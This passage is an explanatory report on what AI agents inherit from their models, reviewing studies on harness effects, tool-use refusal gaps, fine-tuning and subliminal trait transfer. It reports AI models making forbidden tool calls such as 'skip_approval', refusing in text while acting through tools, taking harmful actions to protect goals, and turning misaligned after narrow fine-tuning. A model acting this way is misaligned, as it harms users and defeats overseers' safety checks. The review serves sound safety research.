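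The total number of Qwen derivatives is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares this with Hugging Face's count of 151,448 in August 2026. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a derivative. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base in mid-2025, but more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's count does not cover.

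The model that developers modify most may not be the one that people use most. Lambert and Brand report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2%. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered OpenRouter too limited in its users and models to measure adoption. They instead analysed Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, and found that the share from developers outside the top 20 had grown from about 20% to more than half.

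These results are compatible because they cover different populations. For agents, which need a language model, Lambert and Brand's narrower set is the better guide. But Longpre and colleagues also report that many people get their models from intermediaries. The LM Studio community account, for example, publishes ready-to-run versions of other developers' models. It had 16.4% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's.

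### How many agents are running?

A derivative model is a file, and a thousand agents may be running on it, or none, so counting derivatives doesn't measure how many agents exist. Counts of agents have to come from other sources, and the available ones measure quite different things.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites figures from other sources for early 2026, when Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents. Only 90,704 of them, about 12%, were active during the period that Yee and Sharma analysed. The active figure is the better measure, though it covers only one website.

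OpenClaw, the framework behind many of those agents, had more than 2 million monthly active users, and one user may run several agents. SecurityScorecard, a security company, found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet. This count excludes properly configured installations.

Surveys and forecasts are even further from a count of agents, because neither adoption rates nor dollar values can be converted into one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. It also cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could automate work worth $2.9 trillion in the United States by 2030, and warns that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

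There is also no agreed unit for counting agents. One request to Claude Code could start a tree of 85 agents that disappears within the hour. A count of agents running at noon would probably miss them, while a count over the whole day would include all 85.

The Index's snapshot ends on 31 December 2025, and OpenClaw was not among the 95 candidates. The Index also excludes specialised agents, companies' internal agents and anything that takes programming to set up. "Nearly all" therefore applies only to prominent general-purpose products outside China at the end of 2025. The Index counts each enterprise platform once, whether its customers run ten agents on it or a million. There is no total for running agents, so the share that use GPT, Claude or Gemini could be higher or lower.

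## What does an agent inherit when the model is left unchanged?

Like many agent builders, the travel company runs its booking agent on a hosted model whose weights it cannot change. Some of the agent's traits roughly match those the model's developer saw in testing. But experiments in 2026 found that other traits, especially the refusal of harmful requests, differed greatly between a model in a chat and the same model with tools.

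### Same weights, different text

Given an input text $x$, a language model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$. A harness changes $x$ but not $\theta$, so any habit the model acquired in training is present at every step without anyone having to pass it on.

A habit, though, is a pattern across many inputs, and a developer can test only some of them. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes four ways an agent's situation differs from a test question. First, the inputs are longer and messier. A test might tell a model that the company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to pick up the same fact from a staff email that also covers lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Second, the agent puts together its own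 actions instead of choosing between "yes" and "no". Third, it acts over many steps, each of which changes what it reads next. Fourth, the harness prompts it to plan, reason and consult its memory.

Long runs can also make a rare behaviour common. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at any step. A test with one answer per question would find a rate of 1%. If an agent takes 100 steps with the same independent chance at each, the probability of at least one harmful action is

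$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The model's disposition is the same in both cases. Real steps are not independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models make more mistakes once their earlier answers contain some, so the true figure could be worse.

### Six models in three harnesses

The largest of these experiments is Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. David Gringras of Harvard took six leading models from February 2026 and gave them 2,617 test items, first directly and then inside three simple harnesses. The items came from four sets:

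- BBQ (800 items) tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people.
- TruthfulQA (817) asks questions that invite popular misconceptions.
- A sycophancy set (500) asks for opinions after the questioner has revealed their own.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous.

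All but the last are multiple-choice.

In the ReAct harness, the model could reason and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") answered them, and a final call combined their answers.

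Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance, along with a rule that any difference smaller than two percentage points would count as negligible. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The excluded answers included 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from an older Gemini model by mistake, so the study has no sycophancy results for Gemini.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. ReAct and the critic therefore met the two-point standard. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct questioning, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The table gives each model's direct score and the change in points under each harness.

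| Model | Asked directly | ReAct | With critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The average changes for ReAct and the critic are small because larger changes on individual test sets cancel out. The critic raised scores on TruthfulQA by about 4 points and lowered them on BBQ by more than 7. The BBQ loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions to look for bias probably led the model to answer that the question couldn't be settled. Only four of the twelve combinations of harness and test set met the two-point standard.

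The ReAct result is also weak evidence about agents that act in the world. The models used a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs, and none of the tools could reach anything outside the test. Gringras acknowledges this and also discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, built most of the test software, which is a conflict of interest. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points.

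### Why map-reduce scored lower

When the model split a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found lettered options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that the workers received. The workers answered as if the question were open-ended. The last call received the options and had to choose one from answers written without them.

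Open-ended questions do not by themselves make models less safe. In a separate experiment with matched items, models scored about 5 points higher on BBQ and 20 points higher on the sycophancy test when they answered in their own words, although a different scoring method may explain part of the gain. The problem presumably comes from the mismatch between the workers' answers and the choice required in the last call.

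To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 in map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186. DeepSeek fell from 162 to 101, then recovered to 141. GPT-5.2 and Mistral also recovered part of their loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options explain most of the fall for Opus and less for the others. This slightly overstates their effect, because the new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account.

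A smaller comparison, on 50 BBQ items, supports the same conclusion. LangChain's version of map-reduce lets the workers see the original question. DeepSeek lost 4 points in that version, compared with 28 in Gringras's.

So the 7.3-point loss reflects one way of dividing a task, and other ways may lose much less. The unwanted Lisbon ticket had a similar cause, since the flight sub-agent never received the traveller's own wording.

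Map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Opus resisted the questioner's opinion in 49.0% of cases when asked directly and in 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Someone who chose Opus for its willingness to disagree would have got an agent that, in this harness, did so only slightly more often than one built on Llama 4.

Gringras tentatively suggests that splitting the task may shield workers from social pressure, unless the model passes the pressure on. Each item describes the questioner, and a model sometimes copies the person's politics or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did so in about half of the items and Llama 4 in about a quarter, and both gave in to the questioner much more often on those items. But the cause remains uncertain, because Gringras found the pattern by searching the transcripts afterwards and the last call includes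 the questioner's opinion in any case.

### What a 0.5% share of the variance means

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in all these answers each factor accounts for. The test set accounts for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the harness for 0.5%. Pairings of model and test set add 1.9%, pairings of harness and test set 1.5%, and pairings of model and harness 0.5%. Most of the rest, 77.6%, is variation within each combination of the three, such as the difference between an easy question and a hard one.

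The model accounts for only 1.5% by the same measure, so the 0.5% does not prove that the model decides an agent's behaviour.

Both shares are small because each answer is either safe or unsafe, and single answers of that kind vary a great deal. Across the four conditions, about 73.7% of answers were safe, which gives a variance of $0.737 \times 0.263 \approx 0.194$. The four averages (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) lie close together, with a variance of only about 0.00086. That is roughly 0.4% of the variance in single answers, close to the published share. An effect as serious as one extra unsafe answer in 14 therefore accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance.

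The harness share also leaves out effects that cancel out across models. Under map-reduce, Opus and Llama 4 shift in opposite directions on sycophancy. This hardly changes the map-reduce average, so the shifts are counted under the pairing of model and harness instead. The share depends on which harnesses Gringras chose. It would have been higher if a second harness like map-reduce had replaced ReAct.

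Other researchers have found a larger role for the software around the model. Gringras cites Yin and colleagues, who tested agents on 750 physical tasks of the kind a household robot might face and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. He also cites an article by Breunig and Sriraman, who argue that system prompts shape an agent as much as its model does. These results can all be true, because how much the model matters relative to the harness depends on how much the models and harnesses differed and what the agents had to do.

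A company choosing a model has more reason to care whether the safest model in one setting will also be the safest in another. Gringras estimated this on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models' overall scores would rank them the same way across other harnesses and test sets. The estimate was 0.25, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the ranking would hold.

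### Do test answers predict actions?

The data in Gringras's main experiment are all answers to questions, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that we can predict how an agent will act from such answers. They criticise questionnaires, which describe a situation and ask the model what it would do or what would be right. They argue that treating the answers as evidence about agents requires assuming that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour in whatever harness it ends up in. They call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and see no good evidence for it.

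One of their arguments is that models often change their answers when someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different predictions of what it would do in the same situation, at least one is wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is uneven, and much of it concerns ability. In one study they cite, a simple harness raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a harness can change what a model is able to do, but not that it changes what the model is willing to do. They also reason that nobody would bother to develop harnesses if the bare model's answers already revealed their effects. But companies build harnesses to get work done, and a harness could make an agent far more useful without changing what it refuses to do. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

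Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young have a stronger point about training. Developers mostly teach a model to be safe by rating short written replies, which are more like questionnaire answers than agents' work. A developer can also train the model inside a harness, but other companies will then put it in harnesses the developer has never seen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

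Gringras's results suggest that a harness often leaves a model's answers intact when it passes on the whole question. Researchers have separately tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests when it can act, by giving it the same request with and without tools.

### The same request in chat and with tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to comply. The researchers gave the prompts to five open-weight models in a minimal harness without memory or planning, then checked the tool calls with twenty rules written as code. One rule catches calls that enter "skip_approval" in the field for an approval number.

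Their main measure is the share of harmful requests refused by a model in chat for which the same model made a forbidden call once it had tools. The last three columns divide the results by the type of system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
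| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but once they had tools, Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often as Llama's. A builder who tested them only in chat would have had no reason to prefer either. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

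In the table, the simple average across the five models is 32% with the neutral system prompt, 16% with safety reminders and 34% with encouragement to use tools. Averaged across the three prompts, the models range from 10% to 53%. By this rough comparison, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of prompt, but adding a few safety reminders takes a builder almost no effort and halved the average.

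One weakness of the experiment is that the versions with tools mention specific tools and the chat versions do not, so the wording changed along with the setting. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used the same user requests in both settings and found that Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Pan and colleagues then looked for the part of the agent's prompt that was responsible. Earlier research had found a pattern of activity inside models that goes with refusing. They measured how well this pattern separated harmful from harmless requests as they added each part of the prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The results for Llama were:

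| Input | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 |
| Adding a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| Adding general instructions on using tools | 0.891 |
| Adding the tool specifications | 0.740 |
| Chat with harmless text of the same total length | 0.916 |

Length was therefore not the cause. Tool specifications normally come in JSON, a structured format with brackets and labelled fields. When Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text with the same meaning, the score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the format but replaced the words with nonsense, the score rose only to 0.776. Small Qwen and Mistral models showed the same general pattern. The researchers suggest that models trained in tool use learn to treat this format as a cue to act.

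If so, an agent builder can undo some of the damage without changing the weights. Pan and colleagues' remedy, SafeKeep, first shows the model a plain-text list of the tools and asks whether the request is safe. The harness supplies the structured specifications only if the model answers yes. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%.

Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal pattern was weaker with tools in four of their five models. But when they raised it to its chat level, most of the models still made most of their unsafe calls, and most of the calls that disappeared did so because the model stopped using tools at all.

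A model can also refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested, and counted 219 cases even when system prompts stressed safety. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that refuse in text after they have already issued the call. A company that searches its agent's messages for refusals could therefore miss the harm.

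Tests can also exaggerate the gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model without tools may reply that it is unable to do something, which is different from objecting to it. The study counts such a reply as a refusal only if the model also calls the request harmful or forbidden. A looser rule would record too many refusals in chat, and then too many failures with tools.

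The gap also appears when the person making the request has no bad intentions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents models with 94 conflicts between an assigned goal and avoiding harm. Among responses that settled the conflict, 52% were harmful when the model described its next action in a sentence, compared with 85% when it had to make a tool call. Responses that didn't settle the conflict were slightly more common with tool calls, but the harmful share of all responses still rose from about 48% to 74%. The tool version also limited the model to five tools, which may explain part of the increase.

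Gupta and colleagues and Pan and colleagues looked most closely at open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and better models have since appeared. The direction of the effect is consistent across these studies, but its size could be quite different in the newest hosted models.

### A role on top of the model

Besides tools, a builder usually gives an agent a role, such as a polite travel clerk or a strict reviewer. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe a model's outlook as layers, each inheriting from the one before: the text it learned from, its later tuning, the system prompt, the application and the live conversation. In this view, a role is added late to a model that already has a character. The argument is conceptual, and only experiments can establish how much the role changes that character.

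Gringras ran an experiment that comes close. Six models each answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions in a chain of four calls, with review instructions that ranged from mild to aggressive. The mildest version changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, so the extra calls alone had little effect. The most aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The most aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in every model, by 0.4 points for Opus, which was already at 98.3%, and by 18.7 for Llama 4. On each benchmark, the most aggressive instructions changed every model's accuracy in the same direction, but the size of the change depended on the model.

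Other evidence suggests that an agent given a role still inherits much from its model. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, describing the agent's role hardly affected the separation of harmful from harmless requests. Moltbook's agents also kept some traits through every change of instructions, though this is weaker evidence.

A role can also interfere with the harness. Instructions for both usually share one system prompt. When Gringras put a benchmark's restrictive instructions into the system prompt of another harness, that harness stopped working as intended in all ten trials with GPT-5.2.

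None of these experiments gave an agent a personality and followed it through a long task, so they cannot show whether an agent told to be cautious with money would still be cautious at its eightieth step, after several failed bookings. To find out, researchers would have to give several personalities to several models and compare whether the personality or the model made more difference, both early and late in the task.

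### What a builder has to measure again

General knowledge is the safest thing to assume an agent inherits from its model. Gringras included 500 factual questions about AI as a control, and no harness significantly lowered any model's score on them. But map-reduce changed 31% of individual answers from right to wrong or the reverse. A builder can expect an agent to answer about as many questions correctly as the model did, but they may not be the same questions.

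A model's test results on bias and truthfulness are a reasonable first estimate for an agent that sees the whole question and has no reviewer, but not for one whose harness divides the task or adds a critic. Sycophancy needs to be retested in each harness, because whether it rose or fell depended on the model.

Refusals need testing with the agent's real tools, and the test has to record what the agent does as well as what it writes. The travel company could replace its payment tool with a dummy, send the finished agent a few hundred requests that should not lead to a purchase, and count the attempts to pay. The test should also cover the sub-agents, since they may receive a shortened version of the request. The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or rewrites the system prompt, even if the developer has not changed the model.

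## What survives when the model is fine-tuned or distilled?

Suppose the travel company replaces its hosted model with an open-weight one and fine-tunes it on 5,000 transcripts of completed bookings. Training changes the model's weights a little at a time to make the replies in the transcripts more probable. The same weights also produce the model's refusals, tone and answers on every other subject. Nothing in this training specifically preserves these, so each may survive, fade or turn into something else.

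The company could also distil a model, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In January 2025, DeepSeek published small models made by training Qwen and Llama models on text from its own R1. A student made this way derives from two models, the one that supplied its starting weights and the teacher that produced its training text.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

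In the classic study *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests, then tested them on 330 such requests. Training on ten examples of harmful compliance raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. The more worrying result for honest builders is that training the Llama model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its rate from 0.3% to 16.1%.

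Both models are long out of date, but the likely cause isn't specific to them. Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. The model usually refuses if its reply opens with an apology and complies if it opens with "Sure". Fine-tuning changes those first few words more than the rest. In every transcript in the travel company's file, the agent presumably starts on the task right away, so training on them would reinforce openings that lead to compliance instead of refusal.

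For *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless web-browsing and coding tasks. The resulting agents were more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. The researchers propose a remedy that fits the explanation above and doesn't change the weights. The harness puts a short, automatically chosen sentence at the start of the agent's response, which restored many refusals without much loss of ability.

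Builders can also mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that this helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour. It is also hard to predict how much safety fine-tuning will remove. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, got surprisingly different safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A builder who ships a retrained model therefore can't rely on tests of an earlier fine-tuned version.

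### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

A model that refuses less will do more of what users ask. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

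On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising dictators or proposing that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The 20% is a high estimate because the researchers had picked questions that brought out the effect. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open-weight Qwen coding model reached only about 5% on the eight questions.

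Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Models trained on the same flawed code almost never gave any either if the user in each example had asked for such code for a computer security class. So the misalignment depended on the assistant seeming to deceive someone who trusted it, not just on the flawed code.

The misaligned model still refused most plainly harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them. A builder who checked only refusals could have concluded that the fine-tuning had done little damage. Misaligned answers became more common when the reply had to be formatted like code, which is relevant to agents because they act through structured tool calls.

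Later work made the effect easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Misalignment reached 40% in some models and appeared even in one with half a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A model trained to give bad medical advice can become malicious in general. One explanation is that the general lesson is easier to learn. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers often find that they can strengthen a trait by adding a particular list, called a direction, to that activity. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found such a direction for misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), they trained models to give bad advice only on medicine, but they had to add a penalty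 for changes in behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the model.

OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) traced the behaviour to internal features that resemble a character type, including one that is active on quotations from villains. They reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in their tests. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that behaves well again in chat may still misbehave in agentic tasks.

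Most builders will never train a model on deliberately bad advice, but a company could do something similar by accident if it trained on transcripts of salespeople who hid fees from customers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In both cases, a careful reader could find something in the training data that explained the result, even if it was only a lack of refusals. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; later version in Nature, 2026) removed that possibility. Its main experiment had four steps.

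1. They gave a model, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt stating that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of these replies. This was the student.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

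The student named owls in about 12% of its answers before training and in more than 60% after training on numbers from the teacher with the owl prompt. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without that prompt showed no such rise.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a harmful trait would pass from teacher to student. Their teacher was a model already misaligned by training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

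The effect mostly vanished when the student was a different model from the teacher. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no effect on a Qwen student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, but Cloud and colleagues report that they started from the same initial weights. The numbers therefore can't be a code for "owl" that any model could read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers within a reply destroys the signal, as does rewording text data.

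### The theorem and a two-parameter example

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the need for a shared starting point less mysterious. Let a teacher and a student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher changes by a small gradient step, which is the small change in weights that most quickly reduces its error on some task. Call this change $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small gradient step, $\Delta_S$, towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. The theorem states that

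$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \ge 0.$$

The dot product is positive when two changes point partly in the same direction and negative when they point partly in opposite directions. Here it cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot move it away from the teacher. If the product is positive and the step is small enough, the student also gets better at the teacher's task, even if its training inputs have nothing to do with that task.

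*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the proof. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. Near the starting point, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. A gradient step that shrinks this difference is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta_T$, and its dot product with $\Delta_T$ is proportional to $\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2$, a squared length, which is never negative. It is zero only if the change in the teacher's weights has no effect on the outputs used to train the student.

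A toy example is a model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is $u$, and its score for some number is $n = u + v$.

- Training the teacher to like owls moves it to $(0.2,\ 0)$. Its number score rises to 0.2 as a side effect.
- The student sees only the number score and minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(n - 0.2)^2$. At the start, the gradient is $(-0.2,\ -0.2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the student to $(0.02,\ 0.02)$.
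- Its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.02, although it has learned only about a number. The dot product is $0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.004$, and the student's distance from the teacher has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.18.

If training continues until the number scores match, the student ends at $(0.1,\ 0.1)$, with half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the number score depended only on $v$, the teacher's change would not have affected it and the student would have learned nothing. In a different model, where $n = v - u$, the same lesson would move the student to $(-0.02,\ 0.02)$ and make it like owls less. In a real network, how the outputs respond to each weight depends on all the other weights, so starting the student from different weights can have the same result.

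The theorem applies only when the teacher and student start from identical weights, the teacher changes slightly, the student takes one small step, and the mismatch is measured suitably, for example by squared error. The owl experiment straightforwardly meets only the first condition. Its student took many steps and learned from a filtered sample of the teacher's replies. Its teacher had exactly the student's starting weights and differed only in its prompt. The theorem shows why hidden transfer is possible, but it doesn't predict the 60%.

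### Beyond one small step

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the theorem's logic holds over a full training run. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise.

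The student never saw a digit during training, yet it classified 55% of them correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Over 100 runs, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their dot product was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit reading, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, so it had not needed to learn the digits to do its assigned task.

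Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* how training networks of this kind on their spare outputs affects the digit outputs through the layers they share. They argue that a helpful component persists over many steps, although the strict guarantee no longer holds.

In this theory, a shared starting point is necessary for transfer but not sufficient. Zhang and Chen found that transfer grew as the teacher moved further from the starting point, then declined once it had moved too far. In a more realistic test, they trained a network to recognise both digits and clothing, then trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. In a narrow network of a simple type, the student picked up about 41% of the confusion. In convolutional networks, the standard type for images, it picked up almost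 none. Simulated quantum networks, the main subject of the study, passed on 95%. Hidden transfer therefore depends on how closely the network ties the trait to the outputs that the student copies.

Language models need a further explanation, because their teachers usually have a prompt instead of changed weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like a vector added to the teacher's internal activity, like the misalignment direction above. This vector shifts the teacher's answers about animals and, slightly, the numbers it produces. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector, which also shifts its answers about animals.

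Blank and colleagues tested whether the vector carries the trait by removing it. When they removed it from the prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the trait. When they reversed a student's change along its own learned vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. The account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model favour those animals, and students did not learn to favour them. Different models represent the same idea by different vectors, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between them. Blank and colleagues say that the vector does not account for the whole effect.

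### Is it an artifact of one training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenge how general the effect is. LoRA is a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ sets the size of the addition. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

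Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B at many ranks. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Best student (rank) | Same student, no system prompt | Student at rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% (8) | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 21.4% (64) | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 50.4% (32) | 12.9% | 10.3% |
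| Eagle | 4.7% | 71.9% (128) | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The effect is large at the best rank but absent at rank 512 and under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that at middling ranks, adopting the teacher's preference makes it easier for the student to imitate the numbers. The table shows results at the best rank for each animal, so it overstates the effect a builder would get from an arbitrarily chosen rank.

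The fourth column shows a second limit. Training used Qwen's standard system prompt, and the preference largely disappeared when the researchers removed it or replaced it with one for ChatGPT. The wolf student's 12.9% is probably the model's normal rate without a prompt, since students trained under another prompt scored about the same without one.

"Artifact" is a fair word if it means that the effect depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three language models. But this doesn't mean builders can ignore the effect. LoRA is a standard method, so many real fine-tunes fall within the range where the effect occurs. The effect also occurs in small image networks without LoRA. And Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

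The dependence on the prompt may protect agents less than it protects chatbots, because a company that trains its agent with the same system prompt it uses in service creates the matching conditions. Nobody seems to have tested this on a working agent, and the two research groups still disagree on basic points, such as whether the effect needs a particular kind of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

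### The student may learn a neighbouring trait

Most of these experiments tested only for the teacher's own trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured every trait in a category at once. In a typical experiment, they trained 30 students, each on numbers from a teacher with a different favourite colour. They then measured how much more likely each student had become to name each of the 30 colours. They did the same for animals and cities, with five open models and with other kinds of data, including chemical symbols and Python code.

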